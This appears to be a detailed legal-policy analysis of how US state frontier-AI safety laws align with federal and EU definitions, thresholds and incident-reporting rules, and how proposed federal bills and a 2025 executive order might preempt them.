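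An international standard for incident data might also help. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common reporting framework, and the EU wants its own incident monitoring to match it where possible, according to Freshfields. But the European Commission's draft guidance setting out that aim covers only high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that the state laws regulate. States could still agree to have developers put the same incident number on every report of an event, so that agencies could remove duplicates without revealing the company's name.

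## Ways a state can match an outside standard

A state legislature can match a federal or international standard in five ways. The choice matters most when somebody later changes or repeals the outside standard. Suppose a state wants to match the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and the European Commission then raises it to 10^26.

| Method | Possible wording in the state law | After the EU's change |
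|---|---|---|
| Copying | "trained using more than 10^25 operations" | The state stays at 10^25 |
| Fixed reference | "above the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as in force on 1 January 2027" | The state stays at 10^25 |
| Moving reference | "above the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as amended from time to time" | The state moves to 10^26 without a vote |
| Deemed compliance | "a developer that meets the EU's reporting rules complies with this section" | The state's own definition stays the same |
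| Duty to explain | "describe how you incorporate international standards" | The state's own definition stays the same |

The three states came to share their definitions and the 2023 order's threshold by copying. Copied text becomes ordinary state law, so amending or repealing the original doesn't change it. A legislature that wants to keep up with the original has to amend its own statute each time the original changes.

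Referring to an outside definition takes fewer words than copying it, but it brings in the outside text's mistakes and cross-references. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, cites "subsection (l)" of section 2 for the definition of a frontier model, but that section has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The intended reference was evidently paragraph 12, since "l" is the twelfth letter. A court would probably work this out, but a state that referred to "section 2(l)" would be relying on it to do so.

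All three state laws already require a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, though the Illinois requirement begins only in 2028. None of the laws names a standard or requires a developer to adopt one. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" this, while New York's uses the word "handles". Gluck thinks "handles" may signal a slightly greater expectation of action.

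This duty can still make a voluntary standard binding. If a company writes in its framework that it follows the EU's Code of Practice on model security, and then does not, the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. A company that promises less runs less risk of a fine, so the duty may encourage vague descriptions.

### Deemed compliance in the three states

Under a deemed-compliance clause, a state keeps its own rules but accepts compliance with a designated outside standard instead. All three laws have such a clause, but they accept only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents. Reporting an incident under the EU's Code therefore does not count as compliance in any of these states.

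| Element | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the standard | Office of Emergency Services may do so by regulation | Office in the Department of Financial Services may do so by regulation | Emergency Management Agency must do so on its website, after consulting the Attorney General |
| Incident reporting in the federal standard | Substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter | Same | Same |
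| Purpose of the federal standard | To assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same | Same, in ways substantially equivalent to the state act |
| Audits in the federal standard | Not required | Not required | Substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter |
| What the developer must do | Declare its intent | Declare its intent and send the state copies of its federal incident reports | Declare its intent |
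| State duties it can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | Office must revoke the regulation | Office must revoke the regulation | Agency must issue updated guidance |

In all three states, a federal standard can qualify even if it does not require reports to the state. New York makes up for this by requiring developers to send the state a copy when they file with the federal government. California does not, so its Office of Emergency Services might never receive a report from a developer that chose the federal route. The office's yearly incident count could then fall simply because developers had switched to that route.

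A developer that chooses the federal route violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Suppose California designated a federal agency's voluntary guidance that asked for incident reports within 48 hours. A developer that had declared its intent to follow the guidance and reported an incident after 60 hours would have broken California law, even though the guidance was not binding and California's own deadline is 15 days. The developer could avoid this by withdrawing its declaration before an incident happened.

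The Illinois clause is broader than the others. On a literal reading, a federal standard could replace the whole act, including the annual disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules, which the clause's conditions don't mention. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reads the clause as covering only the state requirements that correspond to federal ones. The words "to the extent that" support this narrower reading.

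Illinois also sets a stricter test for the federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the audit requirement as a fourth condition added to the clause that the states share. Illinois also changed the condition about the federal standard's purpose. In California and New York, that condition requires only that the standard be intended to address catastrophic risk, while in Illinois the standard must do so in ways substantially equivalent to the state act.

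If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left the state laws in force, the audit condition could be hard to apply. The bill would require a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Illinois requires the federal audits to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. A federal framework would have to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an audit of the framework might be enough, but the agency could reasonably decide otherwise.

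The Illinois act and the federal bill also define large developers differently. The hypothetical conglomerate with $600 million in annual revenue, for example, is large under the Illinois act but not under the federal bill, so it could follow every federal rule that applied to it without hiring an auditor. If that satisfied the Illinois act, the company would avoid the state audit without having a federal one. The agency could prevent this by limiting the designation to developers that federal law requires to have audits.

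The clauses also differ in how the federal route ends. In California and New York, a developer's deemed compliance ends when the state revokes the designation. In Illinois, it lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration, and the clause does not mention withdrawal by the agency. If Congress repealed the federal audits, a developer could argue that its old declaration still protected it. The agency's updated guidance would presumably remove the designation, but the legislature could have settled this by copying California's sentence on revocation.

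As of December 2026, probably none of the three states has designated a standard. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. California's office has had the power to designate one since 1 January 2026, but Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier AI that the office could designate. The June 2026 federal order is not an obvious candidate either, since its voluntary arrangement concerns access to models before release.

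A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as compliant if it had a substantially similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. Article 56 is the basis for the Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, so a developer could use one set of safety documents in Illinois and the EU without the state having to adopt the EU's definition of systemic risk. The bill would also accept certain agreements with federal agencies.

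### Who can change the thresholds

Copied definitions can drift apart if one jurisdiction can update them more easily than another.

| Rule | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature, after yearly advice from the office in the Department of Financial Services | Up or down |
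| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Emergency Management Agency | Up or down |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

California's Department of Technology had not filed its first recommendations by August 2026, according to the California Legislature's register entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department would review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, so nobody commenting by the deadline could have discussed the bill's final thresholds.

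The department must take similar thresholds in international standards into account. For federal definitions it must go further and "align with" any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of California's law. A bill that has not become law does not trigger this duty, so the duty has little effect on the first report. The Treasury's 10^25 threshold is in a federal regulation, but it concerns investment in China rather than the management of catastrophic risk.

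If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to consider recommending the Act's size test. The department could object that the test would exempt well-resourced companies such as the conglomerate. The legislature could ignore the department's recommendation either way.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed faster updates by letting the attorney general change which developers the law covered through regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations to address opponents' concerns. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* expresses doubt that the department will always be able to persuade the legislature, and notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months.

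At that rate, a new threshold would be out of date when it took effect, even if the legislature acted promptly. Suppose it acted on the January 2027 report in that year's session, and the new threshold took effect on 1 January 2028. Over those 12 months, the computing needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 2^(12/16), or about 1.7. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 would then need only about 6 × 10^25.

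New York's regulator has more power than California's, but not over the thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Department of Financial Services may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity. The New York State Senate let the department's new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute, which an agency cannot normally override by regulation. The office could still affect coverage slightly, for instance by explaining which changes to a model count as "material modifications".

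SB 3312, another Illinois bill with the same title as the state's act, would have made the Department of Innovation and Technology responsible for reviewing the definitions, as California did with its own technology department.

The European Commission can move faster than any of the three legislatures. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the 10^25 threshold through a "delegated act", a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to block the change and can extend that period by three more. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of a model's capability, so a state that followed only the threshold could miss part of an update.

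Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising or keeping them. An increase could not take effect for at least 180 days after publication of the final regulation. If officials raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations and then found that models trained with 5 × 10^26 were dangerous, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

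### A definition tied to a revoked order

The history of Executive Order 14110 is a good test of the five methods. Suppose a state had passed a law on frontier models in mid-2024 and wanted its definition to match the order's. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

| Method used in 2024 | Definition left after the revocation |
|---|---|
| Copying the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 |
| Reference to the order as it stood on a date in 2024 | 10^26, and 10^23 for mainly biological data |
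| Reference to the order as amended from time to time | Possibly none |
| Deemed compliance | The state's own definition |
| Duty to explain | The state's own definition, if it had one |

A state that had copied the number would have lost nothing. The three actual laws, all passed after the revocation, still use it.

A fixed reference would also have survived the order's revocation, but developers would have had to consult a revoked document to learn whether the law covered them. If the law had referred to all the models that the order required companies to report, it would have included the separate threshold for biological data. A legislature that meant to adopt only the 10^26 threshold would then have regulated some much smaller models too.

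A law that used the definition in Executive Order 14110 without giving a date would probably have had the same result. Courts usually read a reference to a specific provision as adopting its text as it stood when the law passed, and a reference to a general body of law as including later changes. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), a California statute let foreigners hold land to the extent that a treaty allowed. The United States had since ended its treaty with Japan, but the California Supreme Court held that the treaty's terms remained part of the statute, so a Japanese-owned company kept its lease on a theatre.

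A moving reference, which follows the outside standard as it changes, is the dangerous kind because it could let a president disable a state statute without a vote in Congress or the state legislature. For example, a state might have used one to adopt the definition of a frontier model from the federal executive order that was revoked on 20 January 2025. A developer could then have argued that the state no longer had a definition, and so could not enforce duties that depended on it. The state might have replied that revoking an order is different from amending it, and that the last version still applied. Nobody would have known whether the law had any effect until a court decided.

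Before it was revoked, the order could also have changed the state's law through a moving reference. It told the Secretary of Commerce to replace the 10^26 figure with updated technical conditions, so a federal official could have decided which companies the state regulated.

A legislature could reduce the danger with a fallback clause, so that the last version of the order would continue to apply under the state law if a president revoked it. The state would also need a limit, such as a rule that its threshold could never exceed 10^26. Otherwise, a president could raise the threshold to 10^30, which no company could reach, and then revoke the order, and the state would be left with that threshold.

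Under deemed compliance, the state's definition would have stayed in force after the revocation of Biden's order because it never depended on the order. The order would not have qualified under the clauses that the three states later wrote, since it required companies to report on training, security and safety tests rather than on incidents. If a state had written a looser clause that covered the order, developers would have had to return to the state's own reporting rules after the revocation.

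The duty to explain could not have defined a frontier model. A company that had based its framework on the order could have kept the same threshold or chosen another. If the new threshold was a material change to the framework, current state laws would require the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Limits on handing over a definition

State constitutions give legislatures the power to make laws, and courts limit how far legislatures can delegate it. Copying a standard's text or citing a fixed version of it raises few problems, because legislators can read what they are adopting. A moving reference can raise more, because it also adopts future changes to the standard that legislators haven't seen.

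In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the California Supreme Court said that a state may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but that adopting its future rules is generally an unconstitutional delegation of power. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), however, the court allowed a proposed Alhambra ordinance that would have set firefighters' pay at no less than the average in the city and county of Los Angeles. The court reasoned that Alhambra's lawmakers would have made the basic policy choice themselves, and that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much.

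California could use *Kugler* to defend a threshold that changes whenever the federal or European one does, but the comparison is imperfect. In *Kugler*, Los Angeles and Alhambra were both deciding what to pay firefighters. The EU attaches heavier duties to its threshold than California does, so it might raise the threshold to spare companies a burden that California never imposed. The EU's self-interest would then be a poor safeguard for California.

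New York's constitution is stricter on its face. Article III, section 16 bars an act from incorporating an existing law without including its text. In 1959, voters approved an exception that lets the state's income tax follow federal definitions as Congress changes them, but there is no such exception for AI. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court struck down a state law that had made federal industry codes enforceable in New York. Courts have often read section 16 narrowly, so they might uphold a reference to an outside compute threshold, but writing the number into the state law avoids the question.

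Standards from private bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, create further problems because voters cannot remove the people who write them and companies often have to pay to read them. Requiring developers to explain how they use such standards is safer than letting a private body's future decisions determine what counts as a crime or civil violation.

The deemed-compliance clauses are easier to defend than a reference that changes automatically with the outside standard, because the legislature has set conditions for an acceptable federal standard, a state office decides whether a given standard meets them, and each developer chooses whether to use that standard. If a federal agency weakened its reporting rules, the offices in California and New York would have to withdraw their approval.

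A legislature can also let a state agency change a threshold if the legislature makes the main policy choice and gives the agency adequate guidance. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let an agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027. The early version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it because of opposition to the bill, not because of a court ruling.

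A state could keep a threshold of 10^26 training operations in its statute and let an agency move it within a set range, such as 10^25 to 10^27, after a public hearing. The statute could require the agency to consider any new federal or European threshold and to explain a decision not to follow it. The state could then respond to federal or European changes within months, and its own definition would stay in place if the outside one were revoked.

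## Federal bills that would replace or keep state definitions

A state can choose how to match an outside standard only while federal law lets it keep its own definition. Since 2025, members of Congress, the White House and one AI company have proposed limiting or removing that choice. The newest bills would leave it with the states.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | Would stricter state rules survive? |
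|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general, for ten years | No |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Probably not |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of models, for three years | Not on development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not on those subjects |
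| Senate draft, September 2026 | AI laws, according to press reports | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some AI laws; the company promised to rewrite the wording | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, revision of November 2026 | At most, laws less protective than the bill | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, late 2026 | No stronger state law | Yes |

### Preemption without a federal definition

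On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium included no federal definition of a frontier model or a catastrophic risk. Had it passed, no American government would have had an enforceable definition until 2035 unless Congress later wrote one. California's legislators were still working on SB 53 at the time, and New York's had passed the first RAISE Act only weeks earlier.

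On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The phrase describes how heavy the rules should be but does not specify which developers they should cover. Congress could lighten the burden by requiring little of each developer, or by defining frontier models and catastrophic risks so narrowly that few developers had any duties.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led the effort to strip the moratorium, outlined a more limited plan that would have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with federal duties for frontier developers to manage it. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it would have lost most of their effect, but general state laws, such as those on negligence, would have remained in force.

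### Developing a model and deploying it

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would also preempt some state laws while imposing federal duties. Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could keep generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and rules on how companies deploy, distribute, offer or use AI.

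The state laws regulate both development and deployment. They require a transparency report when a developer releases a model, so a state could defend that requirement as a rule on deployment. A framework covers risk assessment, the security of model weights and the decision to release, and a developer does some of that work while still training the model. Illinois's audit checks the framework, so the audit requirement would probably remain in force only for the parts of the framework that did.

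Reporters read the draft in opposite ways. Roll Call described the three state laws as "federalized", while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state laws such as SB 315. The wording supports a reading between these two, and courts might have needed most of the three years to decide how far the draft overrode state law.

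Preemption does not repeal a state law, so if Congress had enacted the draft on 1 March 2027, the states could presumably have enforced their old definitions again from 1 March 2030. But at the pace of efficiency gains that the Reason Foundation cites, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2027 could be matched in 2030 by one trained with only about 2.1 × 10^25, which the old definitions would not cover.

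In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. That verdict is reasonable if the state laws would otherwise keep working and the federal system would take time to build. According to the official summary, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan), the draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license independent assessors, and would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The preemption would have expired at about the same time as this funding.

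The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the main hazard as preempting state law before a federal system is ready. Congress can displace state law with one sentence of legislation, but evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors will take years to develop. Developers could spend those years under neither state nor federal rules.

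### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, defines the state laws it would block by listing three subjects instead of using the term "development". Section 9 of the U.S. House text would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The clause has no expiry date.

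The bill does not define "new". The word could refer to time, which would let states enforce the duties they already had when Congress acted. SB 53 would then survive. So would most of New York's and Illinois's laws if Congress acted after 1 January 2027. Illinois's framework and audit duties would be a harder case, because the legislature enacted them in 2026 but they begin only in 2028.

"New" could instead describe any duty that federal law does not already impose. A state could then repeat the federal duties in its own statute and enforce them, but could not add to them, so it could keep a working law on these subjects only by matching the federal definitions. For example, Illinois could not require an audit from the conglomerate with $600 million in annual revenue, because the federal size test excludes it.

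The summary from Rep. Trahan's office suggests that the clause has a broader effect than either reading gives it. It describes the clause as targeting closely related state statutes and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Courts give a sponsor's summary less weight than the text, but this one makes it hard to argue that Congress meant to leave all three laws alone. If the sponsors wanted to displace them, they could have deleted "new" and named the laws in the bill.

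The clause may also cover more developers than the federal duties do, because it protects any "artificial intelligence developer", which includes anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. If a state required a safety plan for a biological model trained with 10^23 operations, the state and the developer would each have a good argument about whether the clause blocked the rule. Section 9 refers to catastrophic risks from "an AI model", which seems to include this one. But the bill elsewhere defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* model, so a plan for a smaller model arguably doesn't concern catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

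The clause reaches even further on incident reporting. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and catastrophic harm is only one of its examples. Read literally, it could block a new state rule requiring makers of self-driving cars to report crashes. A court would probably avoid that result because the heading refers to frontier AI, but the drafters could have prevented the problem by writing "frontier model".

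The harm threshold also affects preemption. A state law requiring plans for accidents that might kill between 10 and 50 people concerns harms below the federal definition of catastrophic risk, so the transparency clause might not preempt it. A state law that copied the federal definition exactly would fall entirely within the preempted area, so under this kind of ceiling, matching it can make the state's law easier to displace.

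The list of subjects also omits outright bans, such as the one on deploying unreasonably risky models in New York's first RAISE Act. A ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident report, so section 9 does not expressly rule it out. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models. Still, it would be odd for Congress to expressly forbid the states' mildest rules while leaving it unclear whether states may impose their harshest.

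The next table gives the likely effect on the three state laws, assuming that section 9 reaches existing duties.

| State duty | June draft, for three years | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Goes in part | Goes |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Probably stays | Goes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Unclear | Goes |
| Hire a yearly auditor (Illinois) | Goes in part | Goes |
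| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Probably stays | Probably stays |

New York would lose the most under the July bill, because its law has no whistleblower rules to fall back on. In return, state attorneys general who opted in could sue for the federal penalties and receive the reports. States would no longer write the rules on frontier AI, though they would still enforce them.

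California's and Illinois's definitions would then be used only to decide which employee warnings the law protects. Suppose an engineer warns that a model could help criminals build malware capable of killing hundreds of hospital patients. The federal bill, which lists cyber weapons, counts this as a catastrophic risk, but the state definitions probably do not. The employer would then have a federal duty to plan for a danger that its staff had less protection for reporting. Both states would have a good reason to add cyber weapons to their definitions, even after the federal bill overrode the rest of their AI-safety laws.

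The bill could also leave a period when neither state nor federal law requires a framework. Federal frameworks and audits would be due a year after enactment at the earliest, but the preemption in section 9 has no delay. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and a court held that it displaced SB 53, California could no longer require a framework, and no developer would need a federal one until 1 March 2028. Congress could close the gap by starting preemption on the same day as the federal duties.

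### State wording in federal bills

Much of the language Congress would use to replace the state definitions comes from state laws. The frontier sections of the June draft "borrow heavily" from the enacted state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also takes its tests for a foundation model, its wording for a frontier AI framework, its harm figures and its four kinds of incident from California law.

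State law took the threshold of 10^26 operations from the now-revoked federal executive order, and the two House proposals would bring it back to the federal level. The other borrowed definitions started in California, spread to New York and Illinois, and then reached Congress.

The subjects that section 9 would bar states from regulating also come from state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois added audits, which are also on the federal list. CSIS sees the states as laboratories where stricter bills failed and modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. It suggests that these laws could serve as a blueprint for the federal statute that replaces them.

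The states agreed on most of the wording before there was a federal standard, whereas supporters of harmonisation usually expect the federal standard to come first. A state that keeps California's text is therefore already close to the most likely federal text, and moving closer would make its law differ from those of other states. If New York switched to the FRONTIER Act's size test today, it would differ from California and Illinois in order to match a bill that Congress has not passed and that its sponsor is already rewriting.

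Borrowing also weakens one argument for preemption. Three legislatures and the House drafters all settled on "more than 50 people" and $1 billion, so Congress does not need to override state definitions to get similar ones. It would need to preempt state law to get a single size test or incident report, since the texts still differ on those, and to stop a fourth state from choosing a different definition.

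### From ceilings to floors

Proposals to override state AI laws remained common into the autumn. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions against harm, and courts can apply it without a list of catastrophic outcomes. If this duty replaced SB 53, whether a risk crosses that law's 50-person casualty threshold could matter much less.

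Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for minimum federal standards that states could exceed. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In a separate list of principles, however, ARI accepts preemption of state law if it is narrow and conditional.

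Anthropic's draft got a worse reception after Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws, and that the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to change it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. States lose more by giving up their own laws when the federal replacement is weaker.

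On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision changes section 9 to what the summary calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. The full text was to follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service, but it had not appeared ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast reported on the change.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in their release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The three released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

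Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on one point by requiring federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act and finds that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

Under these bills, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 could each keep whatever exceeds the federal minimum, but how much that is would vary greatly by federal bill. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so state duties could easily go beyond it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. A state duty to publish a framework would add little to that for a developer that both laws cover. The state definitions would matter mainly for developers and risks that the federal law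 left out.

A floor would also let state laws stay in force during any delay before federal rules start. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. A ceiling that took effect at once would leave developers with very few rules during that time.

### Which law is stronger?

A federal floor is harder to define for frontier AI laws than for the minimum wage. Anyone can tell which of two hourly rates is higher, but AI laws differ in whom they cover, what they count as a risk and what they require of each company, so one law can cover more companies than another but require less of each.

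Suppose a federal law requires 12 developers to publish a safety framework. Oregon requires one from the same 12 and from 8 smaller companies. Ohio requires one from only 6 of the 12, but makes those 6 hire an independent auditor every year.

| Law | Frameworks required | Audits required |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 12 | 0 |
| Oregon | 20 | 0 |
| Ohio | 6 | 6 |

Oregon's law is stronger than the federal one on any sensible measure, since it contains every federal duty and adds more. Ohio's rank depends on the value of an audit. If one audit does as much for safety as three frameworks, Ohio scores 6 + (6 × 3) = 24 and ranks first, but if an audit is worth half a framework, Ohio scores 9 and ranks last. Nobody has measured that value, and a company fighting an audit would not agree on it with the state that required the audit.

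The real federal bill and Illinois's law likewise each cover things the other doesn't. The FRONTIER Act's test for large developers, as introduced, would cover the start-up that spends billions of dollars on AI but has only $300 million in revenue, and would leave out the conglomerate. Illinois does the reverse. The federal bill also counts a theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, while Illinois protects whistleblowers.

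Older federal law offers two ways to compare state rules with federal ones. The Clean Air Act lets California set its own car-emission standards if they are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether to grant the waiver the state needs. The federal medical-privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 health-insurance law, preserve a conflicting state provision if it is "more stringent", which they define to include giving patients greater access to their own records.

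Comparing whole laws would be risky for the states. A federal official might conclude that the FRONTIER Act protected the public better overall than Illinois's law, and all of Illinois's law would then be preempted. The conglomerate would no longer need an auditor, because only Illinois's law required one, so the federal Act would have reduced a company's obligations despite being described as a floor.

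Comparing the laws provision by provision is better, but even that can fail when definitions differ. Illinois's audit rule and the federal one, for example, each cover a company that the other misses. The comparison has to be between what each law requires of a particular developer on a particular subject. The conglomerate would then follow Illinois's audit rule and the start-up would follow the federal one, without anyone having to rank the two statutes.

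Congress could avoid most of the ranking by letting states impose additional requirements and displacing a state rule only where a developer cannot obey both it and the federal rule. California's 15-day deadline and a federal 72-hour deadline would not conflict, because a company that reports within 72 hours meets both. The drawback is that weaker state rules would remain in force, so the company would still have to send California a report containing little that the state could not get from the federal government.

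A stricter law is not always more protective, even for the same developer and subject. For example, a state might require companies to publish exactly how they guard their model weights. That is stricter than letting them withhold the details, but it could help a thief. Trahan's summary refers to more protective laws, not stricter ones, so a court might have to decide whether publishing the details did more good than harm. The bill should say who has the burden of proof.

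A state can protect itself by making its law cover everything the federal law covers. Illinois could define a large developer as one that has more than $500 million in revenue or counts as large under federal law. It could also add thefts that injure no one to its list of incidents. Its rules on those points would then cover everything the federal rules did, plus the conglomerate, and would be hard to call weaker under any test. However, the definition would be longer than other states' and would depend partly on a federal text, with the problems that references to federal law bring.

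### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Trahan and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They could change the preemption clauses when they do.

Democratic majorities in both chambers make a ceiling less likely than it was in the summer. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so a likely chair, set out six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In the House, according to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revision. The SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

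A majority is not enough, though, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump, whose administration asked for a light national standard in March, can veto whatever passes. Industry groups will keep pressing for a single set of rules. Sponsors who need Republican votes may have to offer some preemption in return, perhaps limited to the duties that federal law imposes and starting only when those duties take effect. Under such a compromise, the federal definitions would determine which state rules remained in force, so states would have as much reason as developers to argue over where Congress set each threshold.

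## Legal challenges to state definitions without a federal statute

While Congress has not acted, the executive branch can press a state to drop an unusual definition by backing lawsuits or withholding money, and a court can hold that the definition violates the Constitution. President Trump tried to use both executive pressure and constitutional challenges in an executive order he signed on 11 December 2025.

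### The December 2025 order

The order (Federal Register, 2025) sets out a policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". In it, Trump argues that states are creating 50 different regimes and sometimes regulating beyond their borders. The order gives federal bodies five main tasks that affect state laws.

| Body | Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | Created 9 January 2026 |
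| Commerce Department | Publish a review naming "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department | Make states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No notice by late September |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | 90 days after the review names the laws | Waiting for the review in late June |
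| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when its ban on deception preempts state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late June |

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to a June commentary from WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. The broadband notice was still missing on 29 September, when Roll Call published *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

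The order does not define "onerous", so a state could not know whether raising its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, or copying California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, would keep its law off the list. But the order requires the review to identify laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. These could include frontier-AI laws, since most of the duties they impose involve publishing or reporting information.

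An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not a president's policy. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush's memorandum calling for state courts to comply with an international judgment did not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure.

A federal agency can preempt state law through regulation, but only with power that Congress has given it. The FCC's proceeding would matter most to the three states, because a federal disclosure standard would overlap heavily with their laws. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, which do not include training a model. The FTC's statement concerns laws that require models' truthful outputs to be altered, and SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 have no such requirement.

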